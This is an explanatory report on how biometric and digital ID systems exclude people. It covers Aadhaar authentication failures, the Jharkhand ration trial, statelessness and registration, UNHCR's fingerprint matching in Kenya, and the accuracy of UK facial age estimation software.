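Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent* reported that a slide in the court presentation put the success rate for government services at 88%, down from 96.4% in 2013. The rate for private services such as banks had improved over the same period. Another member of parliament later asked about the 12% failure rate, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology replied with the same list of causes.

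The 6.5% comes from Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis*, which reports 20.3 million failures among 312 million biometric checks a month. But the same article also puts checks at about 96 million a day, which would be nearly 2.9 billion a month. None of these numbers can be used as a current official failure rate. The problem persists, though. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* reported that in 2025 members of several parties on parliament's Public Accounts Committee raised concerns about faulty checks.

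The Aadhaar Act of 2016 bars officials from denying benefits to eligible people because they have no Aadhaar number or cannot authenticate, and the Press Information Bureau confirmed in March 2026 that such people can use other means of identification. This is hard to reconcile with Mudliar's account of ration shops where a household without a match or a code gets nothing. Both could be accurate if shopkeepers don't know about the exemption or have no way to enter it in the machine.

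People in the groups most at risk describe similar trouble in Kohima, the capital of Nagaland. For *Biometric Governance and Human Rights*, Ngullie (2025) interviewed 50 people there: widows, manual workers, people with disabilities, people over 80 and settled migrants from Nepal. The paper concludes that Aadhaar has excluded people from food rations and recommends more flexible ways to prove identity. Because Ngullie deliberately chose people from groups at risk, the study can show how exclusion happens but not how common it is.

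### The Jharkhand trial

The best evidence on whether biometric checks change who gets food, which cannot be determined from scanner logs, comes from a randomised trial in the eastern state of Jharkhand. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports the trial together with a study of a later reform. The sample represents 15.1 million people in 3.3 million households.

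The state government installed scanners in ration shops in random order across 132 sub-districts, 87 of which got them early. People there had to obtain an Aadhaar number, link it to their ration card and scan a finger at every transaction. The government aimed to reduce leakage, the gap between the grain it sends to shops and the grain households receive.

The checks alone did not reduce leakage. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a reply to critics by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, reports a 2.4% increase in exclusion. The increase was concentrated among households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the checks began. Beneficiaries in general made more wasted trips to the shop, presumably because scans failed.

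In the trial, failed scans seem mostly to have taken up people's time, whereas a missing link between two records was more likely to reduce the food they received. A better scanner would have done little to help the households with unlinked records. The overall 2.4% understates their losses because it is an average that includes the many households without this problem.

In 2017 the state went further and cancelled ration cards that had no Aadhaar number, calling them fake. At different times it gave totals from 300,000 to 1.16 million. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, an article by Drèze, Khera and Somanchi that criticises how the trial's researchers presented their findings, points out that the trial's own survey data contradict the claim that the cards were fake. Most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, and at most 3% of all cards were fake. Households with unlinked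 cards tended to be poorer, less educated and from lower castes. One cancelled card belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

### Did the checks save money?

One reason the checks had no effect on leakage is that the government kept sending shops the same amount of grain. In July 2017 it began a policy called reconciliation, which subtracted from each shop's delivery the grain the shop should still have had in stock according to the scanner records. Leakage fell as the government sent out less grain, but part of the reduction came out of people's rations.

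| Period | Share of the reduction that came from less leakage | Share that came from households' rations |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 66% | 34% |
| All four months | 51% | 49% |

In the areas with early scanners, an additional 1.6 million people received nothing in the first month. Across all the reforms, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. The policy drew so many complaints that the government suspended it after four months.

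Muralidharan and colleagues, who ran the trial, and Drèze and colleagues, who criticise it, agree on the first phase, which the critics call "pain without gain". They disagree about reconciliation. The critics argue that the state only recovered some of the grain that shopkeepers had accumulated on paper over the previous months, and did not reduce corruption lastingly. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that leakage fell abruptly when the policy began, with no similar fall for sugar, salt and kerosene, which the policy did not cover. Shopkeepers in areas with early scanners had also begun to expect 72% lower bribes for a shop licence, presumably because they thought there would be less to steal.

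The comparison with other goods is good evidence that reconciliation caused the fall in leakage, but it cannot show that the savings would have lasted. In their final comment, Drèze and colleagues (2020) asked whether a brief fall is much of an achievement if the reform behind it collapses within weeks. The 66% is also the most favourable figure. The trial's researchers think the first month is a better guide to the long run because the state enforced its rules more closely then, but an official who budgeted on that basis would be ignoring how the policy ended.

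Much of the harm may have come from the way the state introduced the policy. It held shopkeepers responsible for up to 11 months of grain recorded as unsold, some of which had probably been sold or had spoiled. The trial had randomly given some shops a longer scanner history than others, which let the authors estimate the effect of starting every shop from zero. In that case, they estimate, leakage would still have fallen, though by less, without significant harm to beneficiaries. Drèze and colleagues call this estimate very speculative. The random variation makes it better than guesswork, but nobody tried this policy during the study.

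Firmer evidence shows that biometric checks can work well. In an earlier evaluation, the same team found that biometric smartcards for pensions and public employment in Andhra Pradesh reduced leakage and improved service for beneficiaries. That programme let staff override a failed match by hand and sent payment agents to villages. The team thinks the results differed because Andhra Pradesh's government wanted better service, while Jharkhand's wanted savings and had no override that people could use in practice. The critics favour smartcards because they consider the technology simpler and more reliable. But Jharkhand's results were no worse in places with poor data connections, which supports the team's explanation.

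These trials studied people already on a state's benefit lists. The results probably apply best to displaced people who are registered for aid but lack one of the required links, such as a refugee whose ration card and biometric record have different ID numbers. They give no direct estimate for people who could not enrol at all.

### People outside the failure rate

Suppose 100,000 people qualify for food aid and 90,000 of them are enrolled. Of the enrolled people, 2.5% fail verification and get nothing. The operator reports a failure rate of 2.5%, but

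share unserved = (10,000 + 0.025 × 90,000) / 100,000 = 12,250 / 100,000 = 12.25%

The operator's percentage leaves out everyone who is not enrolled. A perfect scanner would serve 2,250 more people but leave the 10,000 who are not enrolled without service. If a manual override served four out of five people who failed the scan, the unserved share would fall from 12.25% to 10.45%, a limited improvement because most unserved people are not enrolled.

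The reported failure rate can fall when nobody is better off. If the operator removed from the register 1,000 of the people who fail verification, 1,250 failures would remain among 89,000 enrolled people, a rate of 1.4%. The same 12,250 people would go without food. Anyone who sees a failure rate drop after a register is cleaned up should therefore ask how many names the operator removed.

Some of the 10,000 missing people may have unreadable fingerprints, which is failure to enrol in the technical sense. Others may live too far from a registration centre or be afraid to go. Still others may have readable fingerprints but have left the centre without enrolling because they lacked a document the clerk asked for.

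### When enrolment requires proof of nationality

Some countries admit only citizens to their ID systems. Others admit all residents but ask for what the World Bank calls feeder documents, such as a birth certificate or a parent's ID card. Asking for these documents can exclude children because their parents were excluded. Parents without ID cards may be unable to register a child's birth late, and the child then has no birth certificate to show when applying for a card as an adult.

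The World Bank recommends, mainly for practical reasons, that countries give proof of identity to everyone who lives on their territory, whatever their nationality, and enrol people without asking for proof of nationality. Stateless people have often got by with a borrowed card, or with a clinic or welfare card that required no such proof. When one digital ID replaces these cards, people who cannot get it lose services they used to have. The World Bank also suggests leniency towards people who broke ID rules because they had no legal alternative.

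In Rwanda, a 2023 law makes stateless people eligible for the new national digital ID and sets up a dedicated register for them. Other people's testimony can support an identity claim when there are no documents. Since 2021, statelessness has also been a ground for acquiring Rwandan nationality. In Kenya, a member of the formerly stateless Shona community recalled that digital ID registration was the first public registration the whole community could join. These accounts are encouraging, but they do not include a measured enrolment rate for stateless people.

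Norway has better figures. Its population register has a separate code for stateless people and listed 1,626 of them at the start of 2024. They can apply for citizenship after three years of legal residence. Half have become citizens by three and a half years, and 95% by seven and a half.

### Can being in a register make things worse?

Manby (2025), in *Statelessness and digital identity*, argues that inclusion is the wrong test of an ID system. Most national ID registers record whether a person is a national or has some other legal status. An official enrolling someone whose nationality is in dispute therefore has to enter something in that field. If the official enters "foreign", the person is included but worse off, because their status was uncertain before and is now officially recorded as foreign.

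The man from Santo Domingo, whose parents were Haitian, can at least argue while he has no papers that nobody has properly decided his case. If a clerk enrols him in a new register as Haitian because of his surname, every office that looks him up will see him listed as a foreigner. His fingerprint makes the entry harder to escape, since a second attempt to enrol might look like fraud. Even if the verification software matched him correctly every time, it would bring up the wrong nationality.

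The World Bank also warns that clerks who issue ID cards may end up deciding questions of nationality without the training or legal authority to do so, and that parents may not notice a wrong entry in a newborn's record. Manby, who gave feedback on the World Bank's guide, makes many of the same recommendations, including universal birth registration and a right of appeal.

Manby distinguishes three ways to give people without papers a usable identity, each of which has a drawback.

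| Approach | What a person has to prove | Main danger for someone with a disputed nationality |
|---|---|---|
| A separate card for each service, such as a clinic card | Only what the service needs to know | Other offices may stop accepting it |
| One register of all residents, without legal status | Identity, but not nationality | Surveillance without new rights, or officials start to treat registration as proof of citizenship |
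| One register that includes legal status | Nationality or a right to reside | An official enters the wrong status |

Aadhaar began as the second kind. Manby argues that once registration alone gives access to benefits, it quickly becomes a stand-in for citizenship, which gives officials a reason to restrict it. An aid agency that only needs to know whether someone has already collected this month's food could choose the first kind and avoid the question of nationality.

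Another option is to register people explicitly as stateless. Manby accepts that a similar approach has helped refugees, but few countries have a procedure for deciding who is stateless, and children could inherit what becomes a second-class status. Norway's figures suggest that this outcome is avoidable where the label leads to citizenship. But Norway's stateless population is tiny, and the figures cover people who already live there legally, so they are weak evidence about a country that disputes the nationality of a large minority.

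Manby's briefing does not estimate how many people are worse off after enrolling, and the World Bank does not estimate how many have gained. Whether enrolment does more good than harm probably depends on the country. If people need an ID to see a doctor and the register does not record nationality, enrolment is likely to help. If the register does record nationality and clerks tend to treat a minority as foreign, a rapid enrolment drive could wrongly record thousands of people with unresolved nationality as foreigners.

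Recording nationality as "not yet determined" at least avoids a false statement, provided that other systems do not treat it as "foreign". The World Bank advises not showing nationality on the card where possible, because a label, a different colour or even the structure of the ID number can expose someone to discrimination or deportation. Officials can still look up nationality in the database.

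Manby also suggests building the procedure into the enrolment software. If an applicant lacked a document, the clerk could not close the file until they had recorded the reason and referred the applicant to legal help or a review. The software could then produce statistics on why applications stalled and how staff resolved them. Operators could count the people who came to the registration centre and left without enrolling, but not those who never came.

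## Matching people across refugee and national databases

When UNHCR registers a new arrival, staff don't know whether the person already has a record, so software compares the person's biometrics with every record in the agency's database. This one-to-many search can reveal that someone registered in another camp under another name. It can also link two strangers by mistake, and the chance of that usually rises as the database grows. Governments run similar searches on their own citizens, and in Kenya much of the documented harm has come from matches that were probably correct.

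### How UNHCR searches for a new arrival

UNHCR keeps two linked databases. The Profile Global Registration System (proGres) holds people's personal details and case histories, and the Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS) holds their biometrics. UNHCR told reporters for The Elephant's *Project Profile* (2026), a Kenyan investigative series on biometrics in aid, that it currently has 20 million registration records and 15 million biometric records.

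Haberkorn and Jefferies (2023), who describe the system for UNHCR, say it aims to give every refugee a globally unique identity. In a separate article, Haberkorn writes that BIMS takes ten fingerprints, both irises and a photograph from people aged five or older. Younger children presumably account for part of the gap between the two totals. UNHCR uses the photographs mainly for printing on documents, and told The Elephant that it does not run automated face matching in Kenya.

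Registration with a search of this kind typically goes as follows:

1. A clerk records the person's details and captures their biometrics.
2. Software turns the images into templates and compares them with all the templates in the central database.
3. If no stored record scores above the threshold, the person gets a new identity.
4. If a record does score above it, which is called a hit, staff decide whether both records belong to the same person.

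Accenture (2016), which built BIMS, lists that last step, adjudication, among the system's functions. Staff can compare the two photographs and ask about names, relatives and earlier addresses. UNHCR's *Planning and Preparing Registration and Identity Management Systems* says BIMS checks identities in real time across all sites and also works without an internet connection. Staff in an offline camp presumably have to wait for a connection to run the full search.

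### Why the agency adopted biometrics

In 2002, UNHCR began scanning the irises of Afghan refugees returning home from Pakistan so that nobody could collect its cash grant twice. A false match in such a search makes a first-time claimant appear to have already collected the grant. The communications scholar Mirca Madianou, cited in The Elephant, suggests that the checks may have wrongly turned away at least 11,800 people. That is an estimate, and nobody seems to have established how many refusals were wrong.

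UNHCR later used biometrics to prevent duplicate registrations and to recognise people who had lost their papers. Its biometric system, BIMS, also replaced slow manual searches of the records, according to a 2015 UNHCR leaflet. The United States, a donor to the agency, pressed for stronger registration after a scandal in 1999–2000 in which UNHCR employees in Nairobi sold places for resettlement abroad.

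In October 2013, UNHCR and the World Food Programme began checking the fingerprints of everyone who collected food in Kenya's camps. If the prints did not match, staff could confirm the person's identity from a photograph or a short interview, according to WFP. The two agencies spent about $5.1 million on the project and reported savings of $1.5 million a month, so it would have paid for itself in under four months. They attributed the savings largely to less illegitimate use of ration cards, including cards held by local Kenyans who had registered as refugees.

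The Elephant reports that UN auditors who reviewed BIMS, UNHCR's biometric identity system, in 2016 found it difficult to assess how much biometrics had reduced fraud. UNHCR staff were responsible for 54 of the 61 fraud cases reported in 2018 and 2019. Biometrics can stop a corrupt employee from registering refugees who don't exist, but they do little to prevent theft further up the supply chain.

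### How false matches grow with the database

Let *p* be the false match rate for a single comparison and *N* the number of records. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a new person wrongly matches at least one record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

The next table uses illustrative rates. The middle row has about as many records as BIMS.

| Records searched | One false match per billion comparisons | One per 100 million |
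|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 15 million | 1.5% | 13.9% |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 63.2% |

A matcher that makes one false match per billion comparisons is nearly perfect for checking one person against one record. But if it searched 15 million records for each new person, it would give a false hit for about 1,490 of every 100,000 people.

The chance that a hit is correct also depends on how many people really are registering twice. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 are, and the system finds 98% of them. It produces 1,960 correct hits and about 1,460 false ones among the other 98,000 people, so about 43% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. At ten times the error rate, there would be about 13,650 false hits, and one flagged person in eight would be a real duplicate. An office that refused everyone with a hit would then be refusing mostly honest people, which is why the adjudication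 step is important.

The number of false matches grows faster than the database. Each of the 15 million people had to be compared with everyone added before them, about 112 trillion comparisons in all. At one false match per billion comparisons, the full database would produce roughly 112,000 false matches over its life. A database half the size would produce about 28,000.

Combining biometrics greatly reduces false matches. Suppose fingerprints wrongly match once in 100,000 comparisons and irises once in a million, and the system requires both to match. If the errors are independent, the combined rate is one in 100 billion, and a search of 15 million records gives a false match for only 0.015% of new people. But a person who registers twice will escape detection if either scan is poor.

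Not all real systems follow the formula. Grother (2011), of the US standards agency NIST, noted that the number of false hits usually grows in proportion to the size of the database, but stays constant for some algorithms. Such algorithms presumably become stricter as the database grows, which would make them miss more real duplicates. Comparisons are also not fully independent, because a blurred print may resemble many others.

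An accuracy figure is of little use without the size of the database searched. Grother's slides reproduce results from a 2010 Aadhaar enrolment trial with 20,000 records. If a system gave a false hit in one of every 10,000 searches at that size, and errors grew in proportion to the database, about 7% of searches would give a false hit at 15 million records.

UNHCR does not appear to have published a false match rate for BIMS, or a rate of false hits per search. It told The Elephant that the system undergoes regular reviews of technical performance and data quality, but did not directly say whether any of its biometric systems had shown bias. The 1.5% and 14% are therefore not estimates of how BIMS performs. Its true rate could be far lower because it can compare ten fingers and two irises. Another agency considering relying on the system should ask what the rate is at full database size and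 how often staff overturn a hit.

### How Kenyan citizens became refugees on paper

Kenya opened the Dadaab camps near its border with Somalia in the early 1990s for people fleeing Somalia's civil war. Droughts in the same region killed the herds of many Kenyan Somalis, who are Kenyan citizens of Somali ethnicity. Some Kenyan Somali families registered as refugees because the camps had food, clinics and schools that the government was not providing elsewhere. Others registered because they hoped to be resettled abroad.

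Many of those affected were children when they were registered. Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 16 people who could not get Kenyan ID cards, and all said a parent, relative or family friend had taken them to a camp and registered them. Two were under three years old at the time, and four stayed in the camp for only a few days or hours.

The Elephant tells the story of Farrah Budhul Uleh, who got his Kenyan ID card in 1988. In May 2009, with his family close to starvation, he took them to Dadaab. He hid the card and told a UNHCR clerk that they had fled fighting in Somalia, where he had never been. He gave his fingerprints and later received a refugee card with another name on it.

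A search of the national fingerprint records could have caught this immediately, but accounts differ on whether anyone ran one. A Kenyan official said in 2006 that the new system would detect citizens, and UNHCR told Human Rights Watch in 2009 that such checks had taken place in 2008 and 2009. A UNHCR spokesperson later told The Elephant that no one cross-matched records during refugee registration. If anyone did run a search, it failed to identify a man who had held a national card for 21 years.

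UNHCR knew by then that some Kenyan citizens were in the refugee records. A 2008 report on one of its projects, quoted by The Elephant, said the project had helped identify more than 10,000 of them in Dadaab and that they would all be removed from the records within months.

### What the government did with the match

In April 2016, UNHCR gave Kenya's refugee department access to proGres as part of handing over responsibility for registering refugees. The government had pressed for the data for years, partly because it worried about refugees getting Kenyan ID cards.

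Kenyans must apply for an ID card when they turn 18. The National Registration Bureau searches for the applicant's fingerprints in its own system, which covers citizens, refugees and other foreigners, and looks up their legal status in a central population register. Human Rights Watch reports that officials also check applicants against the list of registered refugees and reject those on it. People interviewed by The Elephant described something similar, but the government did not answer the outlet's questions about whether officials search UNHCR's records.

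The bureau issues both refugee and national ID cards, and in 2016 it took inked prints of all ten fingers from people in the camps. Deleting someone from proGres could therefore leave the same match in the government's own system.

Amina Saida was two when her parents moved to Dadaab. *Stateless at Home* (Okata, 2026) reports that when she applied for an ID card in 2022 and showed her parents' Kenyan cards, the registrar told her she was from Somalia because her fingerprints were in the refugee database. She was still waiting in April 2026. Uleh already had a card, but when he asked for a replacement in October 2023, an official told him it was no longer valid because his fingerprints were also in the refugee database.

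A Kenyan without an identity card cannot open a bank account, buy a SIM card or take a formal job. Human Rights Watch spoke to a woman who could not sit her final school exams and to a man who had to register his children as his brother's. In 2021, two people were on their way to discuss the problem with members of parliament when police detained them overnight at a checkpoint.

Human Rights Watch calls these people de facto stateless. Most are probably better described as undocumented citizens, since they are citizens under Kenyan law but lack proof of it. But statelessness depends partly on how officials apply the law, and officials treated them as foreigners for years.

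### A correct match and a wrong conclusion

The fingerprints in Uleh's two records were from the same man, and he had registered as a refugee. The mistake was concluding from this that he was not Kenyan. A more accurate matcher would not have helped him, and it would have caused more refusals by finding more people with two records.

The government had some reason for concern, since a refugee could buy a Kenyan card or borrow a Kenyan family's papers. A fingerprint search is a sensible way to detect that, but a match only shows that two records conflict, and someone still has to find out which one is wrong. Uleh's Kenyan card was older than the camp, which alone should have raised doubts.

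Other applicants also had papers suggesting they were Kenyan. According to the High Court of Kenya's *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), Hamdi Muhumed produced his birth certificate, his mother's ID card, his late father's death certificate and his results from a Kenyan school. Requiring an official to review every match and weigh such evidence within a fixed time would have kept the fraud check and avoided many of the refusals.

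The checks were also inconsistent. Uleh says his whole family was in UNHCR's database, yet one relative replaced a lost card in 2023 without trouble. The Elephant reports that officials assured another man in 2019 that he was not in proGres, but he found out a year later that he was. A third man failed his citizenship vetting in 2019 because his fingerprints were unusable, which has no bearing on nationality. The national system had recorded them as "deformed fingers". He got his card in 2025.

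### How many people were affected

Most accounts give a figure of about 40,000, which almost certainly comes from a joint check of Dadaab's population in 2016. The other figures are counts of people at different stages of being removed from the refugee records.

| Figure | Who it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 40,454 | 24,655 people who said they were Kenyan citizens, plus 15,799 who held or had applied for a Kenyan ID card | The 2016 check, reported by The Elephant |
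| 19,354 | People whom vetting committees had cleared in two counties by December 2021 | The petitioners' submissions to the High Court of Kenya |
| At least 12,000 | People whom UNHCR says it helped remove from proGres | UNHCR's reply to The Elephant |
| 14,000 and 26,000 | People cleared from the refugee database since 2019, and people still waiting | Kenya's refugee commissioner, quoted by Okata |

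The figure of 40,454 could be too high or too low. Some of the 15,799 may have been real refugees who had obtained or applied for Kenyan cards. But citizens who had left Dadaab years earlier were not there in 2016 to declare themselves, and those who were still children would often not have applied for a card yet.

The commissioner's figure for 2026 is lower than the number of people the petitioners said committees had cleared by 2021. The most likely explanation is that passing the vetting does not immediately remove a person from the database. Removal doesn't guarantee a card either. Adan Gure told Okata that officials vetted him in 2020, promised him a card within three months and removed his name from the refugee records, but he still had no card in 2026. To know how many people it has helped, an agency should count the cards it has issued.

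### The 2025 judgment

Haki na Sheria, a rights organisation in Garissa, sued the government in 2021 together with three people the government had refused ID cards. The government replied that the petitioners had caused their own problems by lying, which was a crime, and that the court should let the vetting finish.

Judge John Onyiego ruled on 21 January 2025 that registering as a refugee cannot end a person's citizenship by birth. The judge accepted that the petitioners or their families had lied, but blamed the government for leaving people so short of food and health care that they had to. The judge also found that the agencies that registered them should have checked more carefully who was a refugee.

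The court allowed the petition only in part, and what people gained depended on how far they had got with the vetting:

- Two petitioners had clearance letters. The court declared them citizens and ordered the government to remove them from the refugee database at once and to issue their documents within 60 days.
- Everyone else whom the committees had already cleared was to come out of the database within 60 days.
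- For people still waiting to be vetted, the court said it had no power to declare them citizens. It gave the government 60 days to set up or revive the committees and six months to start vetting and report back.

The petitioners also argued that UNHCR had violated their rights by collecting their data without informed consent and giving it to the government. The court rejected this claim because the petitioners had not proved a specific breach. UNHCR, which has immunity from national courts, took no part in the case, and the judge struck out an expert report from the campaign group Privacy International because nobody had asked permission to file it. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of whether the data sharing was lawful.

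### What followed the judgment

The government missed the deadlines. Haki na Sheria told The Elephant in January 2026 that, as far as it knew, no vetting had taken place in the 60 days after the ruling. Small vetting exercises began in Dadaab and the Masalani area in October 2025, but none took place in Wajir, Turkana, Nairobi or Isiolo, where many other affected people live. The government announced the vetting publicly but did not contact people individually.

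Some people have received cards, including Uleh, who went before a committee in June 2024 and got his in August 2025. But if the commissioner's figures are right, the government has cleared about 2,000 people a year since 2019, and at that pace the remaining 26,000 would take another 13 years. The commissioner told Okata that the work is slow because security and intelligence staff have to take part to prevent fraud.

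Vetting can also require papers that people lack. A notice reported in The Eastleigh Voice's *State resumes vetting exercise for double registered persons* told applicants to bring copies of their national ID cards and other documents, although many were applying because they had never had an ID card. The petitioners in the court case complained that committees had asked for grandparents' ID cards and birth certificates.

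Two other changes in 2025 may help, although neither removes anyone from the refugee database. President William Ruto ended the extra vetting that Kenyan Somalis faced when they applied for ID cards (Kujenga Amani, *President Ruto's Decision to Scrap National ID Vetting for Kenyan Somalis*, 2025). In July, Onyiego ruled that a child born in Kenya to one Kenyan parent is a citizen even if the other parent is a refugee, according to Mwakilishi's *Kenyan High Court Upholds Citizenship Rights for Children of Mixed-Status Parents* (2025). The ruling makes a family's presence in refugee records even weaker evidence that a child is foreign.

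### Refugees recorded as having left

At the same camps, false entries in government records have stopped some refugees from leaving Kenya. A refugee with a place in another country needs a Kenyan exit permit, and officials check fingerprints and legal status in government systems before issuing one. The Elephant found that some refugees could not get permits because these records showed that they had already returned home.

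One of them, a Congolese woman whom the series calls Jessica P, had Australia's approval to resettle there in 2019. In November 2021 a migration official told her that her youngest child had been recorded as repatriated at the age of two. A week later the same official told her that the record was her own. UNHCR's database still listed her as an active refugee, and she still received aid in the camp she had supposedly left, but the exit permit depended on the government's system.

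In March 2026 a refugee leader estimated that about 350 people had been affected and that 180 of them were still stuck. The Elephant knew of at least 31 who could not leave after 2021, some of whom have since left. Canada withdrew some applications because the refugees had no exit permits. One South Sudanese family eventually reached Canada in October 2024, after officials corrected its records.

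Nobody has publicly established the cause. UNHCR attributes it to "a technical error within the government's database", while an official in Kenya's refugee department, according to Jessica P, blamed UNHCR's system and the 2016 population check. That check recorded nearly 70,000 people who said they wanted to go home, so software may have later treated an intention to leave as a departure. But that can't fully explain the errors if the child's record was also wrong, because he was born in 2019. Former government technicians suggested other causes, such as a mistyped ID number or a bulk update that overwrote correct data.

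To get off the list, refugees had to go to the refugee department and prove they had never left, and officials sent their inked fingerprints to Nairobi for checking. Jessica P gave hers in 2021, 2022 and 2023. In October 2025 she learned that the department had corrected her record, but by then her exit permit had expired. A rights worker told The Elephant in 2024 that other refugees could not get permits because their fingerprints were missing from the Kenyan system, so refugees could apparently lose their chance to leave whether or not a search found a record.

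### How UNHCR defends the data sharing

UNHCR told The Elephant that it shared data so that Kenya could gradually take over registering refugees, which is the state's responsibility. It says that only trained officials had access, and only to records from Kenya, and that the 2016 agreement ruled out any use unrelated to protecting refugees. During a police operation against Somalis in 2014, UNHCR refused a request for its data. It also says it persuaded the government not to prosecute citizens who had registered as refugees.

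Those safeguards protect refugees from the police, but the citizens' problem was with another civilian office. UNHCR says it tells people, in speech and in writing, what data it collects and who may receive it. Human Rights Watch found that the agency took no additional steps to inform people when it gave the government access in 2016, and the citizens The Elephant interviewed said nobody had warned them of the risk. A warning in 2016 would have come too late to prevent the registrations, but it could have given families time to correct their records before their children turned 18.

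UNHCR's policy gives people a right to have their data corrected or deleted. Human Rights Watch says there was no procedure for requesting removal from the database, which appears to conflict with that right, although UNHCR did help remove at least 12,000 people. UN financial auditors also found that, by April 2020, the agency had not carried out a data protection assessment of proGres v4, which it had introduced in 2015. Neither UNHCR nor the government has published their data-sharing agreement, so outsiders cannot check whether it allowed officials to use refugee records to refuse ID cards.

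Some data sharing is hard to avoid when a government takes over refugee registration. OIOS, the UN's internal oversight office, describes an inherent tension between the benefits of wider sharing and the risks to individuals. In Kenya, UNHCR could have reduced the risk by first resolving the cases it already knew about, including the 10,000 citizens it had identified by 2008.

### Stale and missing records in citizenship checks

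This kind of mistake can also happen without biometrics. US officials use a federal system called SAVE to look up people's citizenship and immigration status. In 2025 the government connected it to Social Security records and let states check whole voter lists against it. Those records may still list an immigrant as a noncitizen years after the person becomes a citizen, because the entry can date from when Social Security issued their number.

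The Texas secretary of state announced in October 2025 that SAVE had identified 2,724 "potential noncitizens" among more than 18 million registered voters. Counties had to investigate them, and voters who did not send proof of citizenship within 30 days would lose their registration. Travis County election officials said that about a quarter of the 97 people on their list had already shown proof of citizenship when they registered at the state's driver licence office. One county is too small a sample to give an error rate for Texas. Because the search flagged only 0.015% of voters, its overall accuracy would look very high even if every flag were wrong.

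When India's Election Commission revised the electoral roll of Bihar state in 2025, it presumed that people on the 2003 roll were citizens and asked people missing from it for documents from a list that did not include Aadhaar. Anyone who had turned 18 since the 2003 roll could not have been on it, but they could use a parent's entry as part of their proof. In September the Supreme Court told the commission to accept Aadhaar as proof of identity, but not of citizenship.

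Bihar's draft voter roll left out about 6.5 million people who had been on the previous one. The election commission attributed these removals to deaths, moves, duplicate entries and people it could not trace, so the total doesn't show how many citizens lost their vote for lack of papers. Estimating that number would require tracing a sample of the people removed to find out who was still alive, living in the state and eligible to vote.

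## Estimating age and origin when there are no documents

When a person has no papers and appears in no register, officials cannot look up their age or origin. The UK plans to use software that estimates young asylum seekers' ages from facial photographs. Since 2017, Germany has used software that estimates an asylum seeker's dialect from a short recording. Both governments describe the output as a hint for the official who makes the decision, but the tools are meant for people whose true age or origin is hard to establish any other way.

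### How a model learns ages from faces

Developers train facial age estimation software on a very large set of photographs of people whose ages they know. *Facial age estimation* (2026), a public guide from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, explains that the software turns each face into a set of numbers and learns which patterns in them go with which ages. When given a new photograph, the trained model uses those patterns to estimate an age, such as 19. Unlike face recognition, it does not search a database, so it works on someone with no records.

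The model learns only how people of a given age tend to look in its training data. Two people born on the same day can look years apart in age, and the model has no other information to correct for that. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of UK organisations, points out that many young asylum seekers have lived through hunger, illness, trauma and dangerous journeys, which can affect how they look. In a report summarised in EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, the coalition says existing systems have probably not been tested on comparable children.

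That is hard to fix because people without birth certificates, such as the fifteen-year-old girl, have no confirmed age to test against, and some asylum seekers do not know their own age. Testers could use the age that social workers later assigned to the girl, but they would then be measuring agreement with another estimate.

Officers will also choose whom to use the software on, and they will not run it on anyone they are satisfied is a child. The children whose ages it estimates will therefore tend to be those who look older than they are, and a model that judges by appearance will probably do worse on them than on a random sample of children.

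### The Home Office's own test

In April 2025 the Home Office completed an internal evaluation of seven algorithms. It refused a freedom of information request for the report, saying officials needed a "safe space" to debate the subject, but the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy.

The test used 2.5 million images, mostly photographs from visas and residence permits. A smaller part showed asylum seekers, including about 500 people photographed at first encounter, which is when officers usually question someone's age. That is one such person for every 5,000 images, so readers could learn almost nothing about them from an overall average.

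Most of the results concern the "best performing supplier", which Lighthouse Reports could not identify. It may not be Cognitec, the German company the Home Office later chose. The unidentified supplier's software tended to overestimate minors' ages, and on average it estimated that 17-year-olds were over 18. It did worse on female faces. Its average error was twice as large for Sub-Saharan African males as for other groups, and was 4.6 years for Sub-Saharan African girls under 18.

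An overestimate of 4.6 years would make a 14-year-old girl appear to be 18.6. Overestimates were probably more common than underestimates, given how the software treated minors in general, but the 4.6-year average does not mean that every girl's estimate was too high. Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group whose ages officials questioned in 2025, so the errors were greatest for the people most likely to have their ages estimated by the software.

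The first-encounter photographs were "routinely worse" in quality than photographs of the same people taken months later. The testers suspected that stress and hard travel also made people look older, but they could not separate this from the effect of the poor photographs. Photographing each new arrival twice, once with an ordinary camera and once with a good camera and lighting, would help separate the two effects. The Home Office could fix part of the problem by buying equipment if the good picture gave much better estimates, but not if both pictures made a child look 20.

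### Cognitec's results by photograph and region

The best public data on Cognitec come from NIST, the US standards agency, which tests age-estimation software that developers submit. NIST (2026) gives results for the version Cognitec submitted on 30 April 2026, using four sets of photographs: visa pictures from US consulates in Mexico, police mugshots, pictures from US immigration offices and pictures from border crossings. The immigration-office pictures have plain backgrounds and show people without glasses. Immigration officers took the border pictures with a webcam, often in poor light or with the person's head at an angle.

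NIST publishes curves showing the share of 16-year-olds whose estimated age is at or above each possible cut-off. For example, if 70% are at or above 17 and 60% are at or above 18, the software estimated that 10% of them were 17. Lighthouse Reports extracted the numbers from these curves and calculated how often the software would treat a 16-year-old as an adult with a cut-off of 18.

| 16-year-olds tested | Share estimated to be adults |
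|---|---|
| Border photographs | More than two thirds |
| Immigration office photographs | More than one third |
| Born in West Africa, all photograph sets | More than half |
| Born in Eastern Europe, all photograph sets | Less than a quarter |

The first figure is quoted most often, sometimes with the wrong source. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, attributes it to the leaked Home Office evaluation, but it comes from NIST's data on Cognitec.

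Border photographs are probably closer to what a UK officer would take on a busy day at the coast. The software did best on Europeans, who made up less than 2% of the asylum seekers who had their ages assessed in 2025. The difference between the sexes was less consistent. The software misjudged boys more often in the border photographs and girls more often in the office ones.

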